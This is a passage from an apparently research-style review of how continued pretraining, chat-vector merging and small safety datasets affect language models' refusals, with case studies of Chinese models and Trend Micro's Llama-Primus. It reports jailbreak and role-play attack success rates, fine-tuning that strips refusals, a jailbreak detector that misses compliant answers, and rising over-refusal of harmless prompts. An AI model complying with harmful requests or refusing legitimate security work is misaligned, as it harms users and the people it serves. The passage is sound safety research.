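Their test scores are better evidence. Adding Llama 3's chat vector to the 8B base model of Llama 3.1 gave an IFEval score of 72.3, against 71.5 for Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model. But the combined model scored 28.9 on competition mathematics problems, against 49.7 for Meta's model, and 51.9 on a test of using software tools, against 82.1. The vector can only transfer what the older chat model had learned. None of the twelve benchmarks in this comparison tests safety.

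The method also needs both sets of weights, and they must share an architecture and vocabulary. Developers who adapt a model to a new language often add tokens to its vocabulary, so the tables that hold each token's weights no longer match. Huang and colleagues had this problem with Breeze, a Taiwanese model built on Mistral 7B. They left those tables out of the sum and added half of the vector to the other weights.

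### Unsafe responses in Chinese

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, including news, Wikipedia and government reports. For new fine-tuning data, they had GPT-4 generate about 80,000 prompt-response pairs in Chinese, and added some translation and summarisation examples. They do not mention any safety data in their description of this set.

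They tested safety on 200 prompts from each of seven categories of a Chinese benchmark and used GPT-3.5 to judge the responses. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses in three categories and the average over all seven.

| Version | Insults | Crime | Privacy and property | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, Chinese text, tuning | 66.0 | 37.5 | 15.5 | 21.4 |
| Chat model, Chinese text, tuning | 13.0 | 14.5 | 11.0 | 7.9 |
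| Base model, Chinese text, chat vector | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Base model, Chinese text, tuning, chat vector | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 3.4 |

Ordinary instruction tuning taught the base model to follow instructions but did not make it safe, and it followed many harmful ones. The chat model remained much safer than the base model after the same training on Chinese text and the same tuning. This fits Li and Lee's finding that Llama 2 Chat kept some of its protection when they trained it on Chinese without replay. But the table doesn't include the chat model before this training, so we can't tell how much protection it lost.

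The second and fourth rows make the most informative comparison. Both versions had the same Chinese text, the same 80,000 pairs and Meta's alignment training, but one started from the aligned model and the other had the alignment added last, through the chat vector. When the alignment was added last, 5 of 200 responses to the crime prompts were unsafe, compared with 29 when it came first. In a separate test, the continued base model with the chat vector also had less toxic output than the chat model before any Chinese tuning. Their average toxicity scores in Chinese were 0.07 and 0.11.

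In one of the paper's examples, a user asked how to obtain drugs. The chat model that had been trained further on Chinese text and then tuned listed pharmacies, the black market and the internet as sources. Both versions with the chat vector refused.

The advantage was smaller against prompts that hide a harmful request inside a role-play. On 1,000 of these, the tuned base model gave unsafe responses to 46.6%, the tuned chat model to 31.3%, and the continued base model with the chat vector to 23.0%. The version with both tuning and the vector, which did best on plain requests, gave unsafe responses to 32.1%. Huang and colleagues do not explain this reversal, but the extra tuning may have made the model more willing to play the role.

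### Replies in English and the half vector

Llama 2 Chat was aligned mostly in English, and the chat vector transferred some of its tendency to respond in English. The untuned model with the vector responded in Chinese to 92.5% of general questions but only 62.6% of the safety prompts. Refusing in English still counts as a refusal, but the response may be of little use to someone who reads only Chinese.

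It also makes the safety scores harder to interpret. The average unsafe rate was 6.1%, but if all the unsafe responses were in Chinese, 9.8% of the Chinese responses would be unsafe. However, the model with both tuning and the vector answered every safety prompt in Chinese and was even safer, so the vector's protection extends to Chinese output.

The language problem was worse with Chinese-LLaMA 13B, another public model with its own tuned version, so Huang and colleagues tried multiplying the chat vector by 0.5 before adding it.

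| Chinese-LLaMA version | Safety responses in Chinese | Unsafe on insults | Unsafe on crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, no vector | 100% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Untuned, full vector | 20.9% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Untuned, half vector | 99.9% | 47.5% | 17.0% |
| Tuned, full vector | 48.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Tuned, half vector | 100% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Halving the vector fixed the language in both versions but removed most of the untuned version's protection. The untuned version's instruction-following score also fell, from 7.07 to 4.61 out of 10, while the tuned version's score stayed at about 7.9. The tuned version was already fairly safe without any vector, so it is a poor test of how much safety half a vector can add. Huang and colleagues leave the choice of multiplier to future work.

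Restoring conversational ability with new tuning brings back only what the tuning data covers, which can leave out a language. In a separate experiment with a 7B model, tuning on Chinese pairs left it scoring 1.64 out of 10 for English conversation, compared with 7.91 for the original chat model. Using the chat vector instead gave 7.04 in English and a slightly higher Chinese score than tuning did.

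Huang and colleagues also caution that their results don't show that the chat vector can replace RLHF. They could not run a matching RLHF stage on the Chinese model for comparison because Meta has not published its alignment data. They used only automatic judges and did not measure over-refusal, which matters because the chat vector made the model refuse much more often.

### Instruction following in Llama 3

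When Jindal and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on news articles, they also added the chat vector to the further-trained base model. The next table compares this with training the chat model directly. The IFEval scores are calculated per instruction and allow small formatting differences, so they are higher than the strict scores for whole prompts. The last two columns give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first with strict matching of the answer's format and then with more lenient matching.

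| Version | News tokens | IFEval | GSM8K, strict | GSM8K, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0 | 53.4 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| Chat model, continued | 100 million | 45.7 | 65.4 | 69.2 |
| | 500 million | 45.3 | 59.7 | 68.1 |
| | 1 billion | 41.0 | 55.4 | 68.0 |
| Base model, continued, plus chat vector | 100 million | 57.7 | 46.9 | 74.8 |
| | 500 million | 56.5 | 55.3 | 73.9 |
| | 1 billion | 57.8 | 49.5 | 73.2 |

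Instruction following fell steadily in the chat model, but with the chat vector it stayed above the original score at every length. The size of this gain is odd, because it is hard to see why news articles would teach a model to follow instructions. Without any training on news, adding the vector gives exactly the original chat model, which scored 53.4. Jindal and colleagues offer no specific explanation, so it is safer to conclude that the vector preserved instruction following than that it improved it.

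The repair was incomplete in mathematics. Under strict matching, the sum scored 49.5 after a billion tokens, about 25 points below the original and worse than the chat model trained directly. Under the lenient rule, it lost only 2 points. The model could evidently still solve the problems but no longer wrote its answers in the expected form. The news training seems to have caused this, because the base model's strict score fell from 49.2 to 34.0 after 100 million tokens, while its lenient score barely changed. A developer whose software reads answers in a fixed format would notice the difference.

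Jindal and colleagues also tried vectors from other generations of the same family. Llama 3.1's chat vector worked well on the Llama 3 base model and gave a slightly higher average score than Llama 3's own vector. Using another generation's vector hardly worked in Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters. On IFEval, the Qwen 2.5 base model scored 28.2 alone and 26.5 with Qwen 2's vector, while the Qwen 2.5 chat model scored 39.1. They treat this as a weakness of the method in small models. Another explanation is that the weights of the two Qwen base models differ more than those of the two Llama ones, so one generation's vector does not work on the other.

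The paper concludes that a base model needs no new instruction tuning after continued pretraining. The tests behind this conclusion covered instruction following, knowledge and reasoning, but not refusals. Adding the chat vector probably restores Llama 3's refusals too, as it did for Llama 2, but a developer would have to check.

### What merging leaves out

Later projects have used similar repairs, often with little testing of what they restore. *Model Merging* (2026), a survey, describes merging to recover lost skills as common but less systematically studied than other uses of merging. In *The Construction of Instruction-tuned LLMs for Finance without Instruction Data*, Hirano and Imajo (2024) trained a Japanese base model with 14 billion parameters on 370 million tokens of financial text, then added the matching chat vector. The merged model scored 2.58 out of 10 in a test of financial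 conversation, while the general chat model that supplied the vector scored 0.03. The chat model probably failed to produce usable output, so the comparison is weak evidence about the merge. On financial exams, the merged model scored 49.4% and the chat model 49.1%. The evidence on safety is a single example, in which the merged model declined to explain illegal trading and the chat model produced nothing.

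Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, followed two Qwen3 base models through each stage of repair. They continued pretraining the models on 784 million tokens, mostly about Hong Kong or in Cantonese. English replay made up 20.9% of the total. After they added the chat vector, the 8-billion-parameter model scored about 3% higher on a Hong Kong benchmark than Qwen's own chat model, and the 30-billion-parameter model scored about 3% lower.

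As with Llama 2, the chat vector carried over the donor model's language. The 8B model had more knowledge of Hong Kong, but it still reasoned in Simplified Chinese before answering. The team tried to correct this with about 75,000 tuning examples, but benchmark scores fell by 20.5 points for the smaller model and 12.5 for the larger. A quarter of the smaller model's examples contained no reasoning, and many of the Cantonese examples for both models contained very little, so the models learned to skip or shorten it. Tuning after the merge undid the merge's gains, most likely because of the content of the tuning data, whereas tuning and the chat vector complemented each other in Huang and colleagues' main experiment.

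DPO and then reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss in the larger model, which finished 1.2 points below its score right after the merge but could now reason in Cantonese. The project used replay and the chat vector together and had no version that left one out, so it can't show how much each contributed. Its benchmark covers knowledge, culture and language, so it doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

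If no base model is available, a developer can train the chat model on the raw text and then blend it with the original chat model:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_chat + α θ_continued chat

At α = 0.5, the blend keeps half of the change from the raw text, including half of any damage. The developers of Llama-Primus, a cybersecurity model, also merged it with its chat parent. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) does the same for three medical models, but follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

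Yamaguchi and colleagues used the arc method in their 2024 study of chat models in seven new languages. They also copied the weights for the special tokens that mark conversation turns from the original model, because training on raw text, which lacks these tokens, may weaken them. This kept more English ability and instruction following than the chat vector did. In safety and the new languages, it was competitive with the chat vector and improved on the original chat model more consistently. However, Harmon and colleagues found that blending a coding model with its base model made the coding model worse.

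### How few examples restore refusals

Recent work suggests that a developer needs very little safety data to restore refusals after fine-tuning. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, damaged Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct by training them on harmless instructions from Alpaca. Five passes over 100 examples raised the attack success rate on Llama from 6.2% to 75.4%. Tuning the damaged models on 10 safety examples brought the rate to zero, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 harmless examples. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report full recovery in five models from a single safety example, even after fine-tuning on harmful data.

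Guo and colleagues think this works because fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognize harm and disrupts only the last step, which turns that recognition into a refusal. To test this, they copied the aligned model's last-layer activations into the damaged model, which restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model computes its next word directly from the last layer, so the swap would transfer most of the difference between the models whichever layer it began in.

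Another of their experiments supports the idea better. Without changing any weights, they made damaged models start each response with "I'm sorry". The attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in a Llama model that had received 10,000 extra safety examples before the damage, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one that had received 256. Qi and colleagues had similarly found that forcing responses to start with an apology made even a base model refuse.

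The study's main tests measure only attack success rate and multiple-choice exam scores, so they don't rule out that the repaired models often refuse harmless requests. The exam scores do show that safety tuning doesn't undo other damage. For the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, full training on 5,000 Alpaca examples had cut the MMLU score from 66.5% to 30.6%, and the repair raised it by only 2 points.

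These repairs also follow fine-tuning rather than continued pretraining. A model trained on billions of tokens of raw text may have lost more than what its final training stage taught it, and it may never have learned to refuse in a new language. Ten English examples might not be enough for such a model.

### Whether the repair lasts

Results from the models with extra safety examples also suggest that a little further training, even on harmless data, can undo much of such a repair. Before that training, the Llama versions with 256 and 10,000 extra safety examples both had an attack success rate of 0%, compared with 6.2% for Meta's own chat model. After training on 100 harmless examples, the version with 256 gave harmful responses to 85.7% of the test prompts, the version with 10,000 to 59.6%, and Meta's model to 75.4%. In Qwen 2.5, both versions with extra safety training ended up worse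 than the ordinary chat model.

LoRA slowed the collapse. With it, the Llama version that had 10,000 extra examples reached only 11.0% after 100 harmless examples, and 31.2% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues did not directly test whether a repair lasts, by retraining a repaired model, but there is little reason to expect the effect of 10 repair examples to outlast that of 10,000 preventive ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that continuing safety training on selected tokens restores safety and also helps the model resist attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer. Until someone tests such repairs under repeated updates, developers should end every round of domain training with safety tuning.

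### Do domain models need more preference training?

Preference training restores refusals only if its comparisons favour them. Lu and colleagues found that DPO on comparisons chosen for helpfulness removed refusals. The Cantonese project had a milder version of the same problem. Its DPO data favoured longer answers, and its larger model followed the benchmark's instruction to reply with a single letter 99% of the time after the merge, 70% after tuning and 10% after DPO.

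The case for extra safety training is stronger when a field has risks that general alignment does not cover well. A medical assistant, for example, sometimes needs to respond with caution instead of refusing or simply complying. *PolicyAlign* (2026) tests safety training for medicine, law and finance on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Its method improved medical safety and largely preserved accuracy on medical exams, while ordinary supervised tuning preserved much less of that accuracy. The model had not been through continued pretraining, so the result supports using specialised safety data in any medical chatbot but does not show that continued pretraining creates a special need for RLHF or DPO.

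### What replay and realignment cost

Huang and colleagues made three passes over their 80,000 tuning pairs. Assuming 300 tokens per pair, that is 72 million tokens, about a seventh of the 500 million that 5% replay uses in a run of 10 billion. The chat vector requires no training tokens.

Jindal and colleagues estimate that full instruction tuning takes about 2,000 times as much computing as continued pretraining on 100 million tokens. They assume 25 million examples of 8,192 tokens each, trying to match Meta's own effort. By the same formula, one pass over 80,000 short pairs would take about a quarter as much computing as the news run.

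Real projects fall between these extremes. *Soro* (2026), a Tajik model, used 1.9 billion tokens of raw text and only 40,000 tuning examples, then tried merging in Google's Gemma 3 chat weights. *Customizing a Large Language Model for VHDL Design of High-Performance Microprocessors* (2025) reports that each tuning run took 18 hours on 32 graphics processors, or 576 processor-hours. The team wanted a tuned version of every model it evaluated, so it tried merging with an existing chat model instead. For the 8B Cantonese model, tuning took 47 processor-hours, DPO 14 and reinforcement learning 441. The continued pretraining took 103 hours on a different kind of chip.

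Collecting the data may cost more than training on it. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 write their pairs. Writing 80,000 pairs would take people more than 13,000 hours at ten minutes each. General replay avoids this expense, but replaying instructions and refusals requires the same collection work as tuning. The 80,000 pairs would make up only 0.24% of the 10-billion-token run, and the developer would have to repeat them about 21 times to reach 5%.

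Neither Huang and colleagues nor Jindal and colleagues included a run with replay, so their results don't show whether replay works better than restoring alignment afterwards. Huang and colleagues came close to a fair test when they trained Llama 2 Chat on 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese and then on the 80,000 pairs. A second run with those pairs mixed into the Chinese text, at about 0.8% of the tokens, would have shown whether the same data works better during continued pretraining or after it. Testing refusals would also require some of the pairs to contain them.

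Developers have to decide before training starts whether to train the chat model or the base model. Refusal replay protects a chat model while it trains on the new text, whereas the chat vector requires training the base model.

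## Llama-Primus: a cybersecurity model merged with its chat parent

Trend Micro, a security software company, trained a chat model on raw cybersecurity text, repaired it by tuning it and merging it with the original chat model, and published safety scores for the result. *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and made two passes over 2.77 billion tokens.

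### What the corpus contained

About 190 million tokens came from hand-picked sources, such as vulnerability databases, threat reports and security companies' websites. The other 2.57 billion came from FineWeb, a cleaned public collection of web pages. To find these pages, the researchers trained a small classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 for relevance to security, and kept everything above 0.003.

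A threshold this low let in some ordinary web text. In samples checked by GPT-4o, more than 60% of the higher-scoring pages were about security, compared with fewer than half of those scoring below 0.003. Yu and colleagues mention that general text can reduce forgetting, but they set the threshold to keep security text in the majority. The corpus therefore included some general replay data by accident, and nobody chose or measured its proportion.

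The team did not add instruction collections, conversations or refusals. They used language models to rewrite some badly formatted pages as blog posts, textbook units or sets of three questions and answers. The question sets were not in a chat format, but they may have given the model a little practice in answering, like the exercises Cheng and colleagues built from medical papers.

The peak learning rate was 10⁻⁶, 30 times lower than Li and Lee's, which may have limited the damage. But the batches were small, so the run made roughly 28,000 weight updates, compared with about 250 in Li and Lee's, and the weights didn't necessarily move less.

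### Tuning and merging

After continued pretraining, the model tended to continue a prompt instead of following it. The team did not run MT-Bench, the conversation test, at this point, so the size of the loss is unknown. They then tuned the model on 835 examples, of which 339 are general conversations written by GPT-4o and 496 are security tasks, such as explaining an alert or analysing a suspicious command. The model card describes the whole set as around 1,000 security tasks. The team included the security tasks so that the model would not forget its security knowledge while relearning to follow instructions.

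None of the listed task types teaches refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored the security responses for helpfulness, and the team kept only those rated at least 8 out of 10. This filter would probably remove any refusals GPT-4o had written.

The last step was a merge with the original chat model, using a method called DARE-TIES:

1. Subtract the weights of the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, from those of the tuned security model and from those of the chat model, as for a chat vector. This gives two sets of changes.
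2. Randomly delete a share of the changes in each set and enlarge the rest to compensate.
3. Where the two sets would move a weight in opposite directions, keep only the direction with the larger weighted total.
4. Add the remaining changes to the base model, giving the security model's changes a weight of 0.75 and the chat model's a weight of 0.25.

The security model descends from the chat model, so its changes already include the chat training. Suppose chat training raised a weight by 0.4 and the security training raised it by another 0.2. The two changes from the base model are then 0.6 and 0.4. Ignoring the random deletions, the merge raises the weight by

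0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55

This keeps all of the chat training and three quarters of the security training. For weights like this one, the merge is close to a simple blend of the security model and its chat parent.

The researchers tried 11 ratios, from an equal split to the security model alone. They chose the ratio with the highest combined score, which was weighted 30% MT-Bench and 70% security tests and did not include safety.

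| Stage | Security total | Gain over original | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.29 | none | 8.35 |
| After continued pretraining | 2.66 | 15.9% | not measured |
| After tuning | 2.62 | 14.3% | 7.91 |
| After merging | 2.63 | 14.8% | 8.29 |

The merge reversed most of the remaining decline in conversational performance without lowering the total security score. This result may be slightly overstated, because the team chose the merge ratio using the same tests it reports.

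The 15.9% gain is also smaller than it sounds. The total is the sum of the scores on six tests minus the average error on a seventh, in which the model predicts how severe a vulnerability is on a ten-point scale. That error fell from 1.27 to 1.09, which accounts for about half of the gain. Accuracy on the four multiple-choice tests rose by only 0.4 to 2.6 points. MMLU accuracy, a measure of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 67.6% to 66.3% after continued pretraining, and was 66.6% after the merge.

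Adding more tuning data made the result worse. When the team tuned on all 2,239 examples they had generated, without filtering, before merging, MT-Bench fell to 7.97 and the security total to 2.44. Yu and colleagues attribute the smaller set's better results to its quality. But general conversations made up 41% of the smaller set and only 15% of the larger one, so the mixture could also explain the difference.

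### Which direction is safer

Trend Micro's *Primus* model card compares the original and merged models on the over-refusal test XSTest and on nine tests from garak, NVIDIA's open-source tool for probing language models for weaknesses. It is unclear from the card whether a higher percentage is better. The score on the malware test doubled, so the merged model either resists twice as many attempts as the original or fails twice as many.

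According to garak's *FAQ*, a higher passing percentage is better, and the *Calibration* page defines the pass rate as 1 minus the attack success rate. But the sample output in the *reading the results* guide also includes a failure rate, so the card could in principle list either rate.

The card's figures are almost certainly pass rates. The original Llama model scored 100% on both a test that hides requests in encoded text and a test for output that could leak a user's data. If these were failure rates, the model would have failed every attempt.

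XSTest comes from a separate project. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) explain in *XSTest* that a model should comply with the test's safe prompts and, for most uses, refuse the unsafe ones. Inspect Evals' *XSTest* page lists 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The card's scores of 93.2% and 83.2% equal exactly 233 and 208 prompts out of 250, but not whole numbers of prompts out of 200 or 450, so the row probably covers only the safe prompts. The scores are probably the share of prompts the model answered, because a refusal rate of 93.2% for the original model is not believable when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the similar Llama 3 8B Instruct refused only 4.8% of the safe prompts.

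With these readings, a higher score is better in every row.

| Test | Original | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 28.98% | 41.70% |
| Malware requests | 14.34% | 29.00% |
| False answers to hard questions | 59.67% | 84.20% |
| Reproducing copyrighted text | 95.71% | 96.90% |
| Requests in encoded text | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Data leaks through output | 100.00% | 98.30% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 75.55% | 74.00% |
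| Other injected instructions and false claims | 77.08% | 72.10% |
| Toxicity prompts | 90.03% | 85.40% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 93.20% | 83.20% |

The merged model resisted more jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around safety training) and more malware requests, though it still failed 71% of the malware attempts, down from 86% before the training. It also left 42 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts unanswered, up from 17. A greater tendency to refuse would explain all three changes, so they don't show that the model became better at recognising harm. Its toxicity score got slightly worse.

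In their ethics statement, Yu and colleagues say the garak results show no significant differences. That is fair for the small changes but odd for a malware score that doubled. The card gives one percentage per test, without the number of attempts or a margin of error, so readers can't judge which changes could be due to chance. garak's developers don't claim scientific validity and warn against comparing scores from different tests.

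A model can also pass a jailbreak test without refusing. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, one jailbreak detector searches the response for fixed markers such as "[DAN]", so it would miss a response that complies with the request but leaves out the marker. Some of the apparent improvement against jailbreaks could therefore come from the model following the jailbreak's formatting instructions less closely.

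### The missing stages

Trend Micro published safety scores only for the original model and the final merged one. Continued pretraining may have removed many refusals that the tuning and merge then restored, or it may have left them intact. These scores therefore can't show how much raw security text damages safety or how much of that damage a merge repairs.

The merged model's malware score is well above its parent's. The merge is an unlikely cause, because blending a model with its parent would normally move its behaviour back towards the parent's. The security text or the tuning is more likely, but this is only a guess, since blending weights does not always blend behaviour.

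Running the same tests on the model after continued pretraining and again after tuning would settle much of this. Yu and colleagues promised to release all their trained models, so outsiders could run these tests. But the comparison would not show whether refusal replay would have worked better, since the project had no version with replay.

### Fine-tuning on descriptions of attacks

*Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) found a large loss of safety after fine-tuning four models on security data. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The study also used garak but reported failure rates, which rose by 40 to 64 points across all the categories tested. In the category that includes malware and toxicity tests, the models failed 12% to 14% of the time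 before fine-tuning and 70% to 75% afterwards.

Differences in the training data explain much of the contrast with Llama-Primus. ElZemity and colleagues used 54,928 instruction-response pairs that describe how to carry out attacks, with pseudo-code but no working malicious code. About 35% of the data concerned malware and 25% phishing and other social engineering. Each pair contained a request for harmful help and a response that provided it, so the model was trained directly to comply. The Primus corpus was mainly documents about attacks and defences, without user requests. ElZemity and colleagues also used a learning rate 200 times as high as the one used for Llama-Primus.

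The result is therefore closer to Qi and colleagues' finding that training on harmful examples quickly removes refusals than to a test of continued pretraining. It is unclear whether the models refused harmful requests before this training. The paper's references link to base versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma, but its discussion describes the original models as often rejecting harmful requests, which suggests chat versions.

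ElZemity and colleagues describe their results as independent validation of *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset. However, the same three researchers wrote both papers, so the new study mainly adds a different testing tool.

They also tried to make the data safer. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote each pair to add warnings, legal limits and an explanation of how defenders use the information, while keeping the technical content. Several commercial models had refused the task. Models fine-tuned on the new version failed 11% to 13% of the tests in the category that includes malware, slightly fewer than the original models. Their misinformation scores were 1 to 5 points worse than the originals'.

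This suggests that how a text presents dangerous knowledge can matter as much as its subject. But ElZemity and colleagues list no test for over-refusal, and their results cover safety and running time, not performance on security work. The rewritten data may have taught the models to refuse or lecture security staff. Nobody has tried the same rewriting on a corpus the size of Primus.

### When the domain overlaps with what the model refuses

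A model trained on cybersecurity text can hardly avoid reading about things it was trained to refuse, because the knowledge analysts need to stop attacks can also help someone plan them. Text on Taiwanese contract law doesn't have much of this overlap. The Primus corpus includes more than 7,000 descriptions of malware and over 550,000 of vulnerabilities, and one of the Primus benchmarks tests whether the model can identify the attack techniques in a report.

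The topic of a request is therefore a poor guide to whether the model should answer it. Explaining what a suspicious command does is ordinary work for a security team, but writing a command to steal passwords may not be. Companies do hire people to attack their systems and find weak points, so even that depends on the user, and a chat model usually can't verify who is asking.

This makes refusal data harder to write. If every replayed example that mentions malware ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse the questions it was built to answer. The developer would need to include harmless requests on the same subjects, paired with helpful responses. The tradeoff that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found between over-refusal and harmful answers is likely to be worse in security, where harmful and harmless requests look so alike.

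Matching the original chat model is also a doubtful goal, because it would preserve both the refusals that hinder analysts and Llama's weakness on malware requests. A developer first has to decide which requests the finished model should answer, and then train it on that policy.

General safety tests are a poor check on such a policy. XSTest covers many kinds of harmless requests, so the 10-point drop doesn't show how often Llama-Primus refuses legitimate security work. The multiple-choice security exams don't show this either, because a model can answer them correctly and still refuse to explain malware to an analyst.

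Other fields have a smaller version of the same problem. A toxicologist may need to know lethal doses, and a fraud investigator has to understand how a scam works. Aurora-M's warnings and general information might suit a public chatbot but would often be too vague for these specialists. Yu and colleagues recommend Llama-Primus for research only and advise anyone who deploys it to assess the risks and add safeguards.
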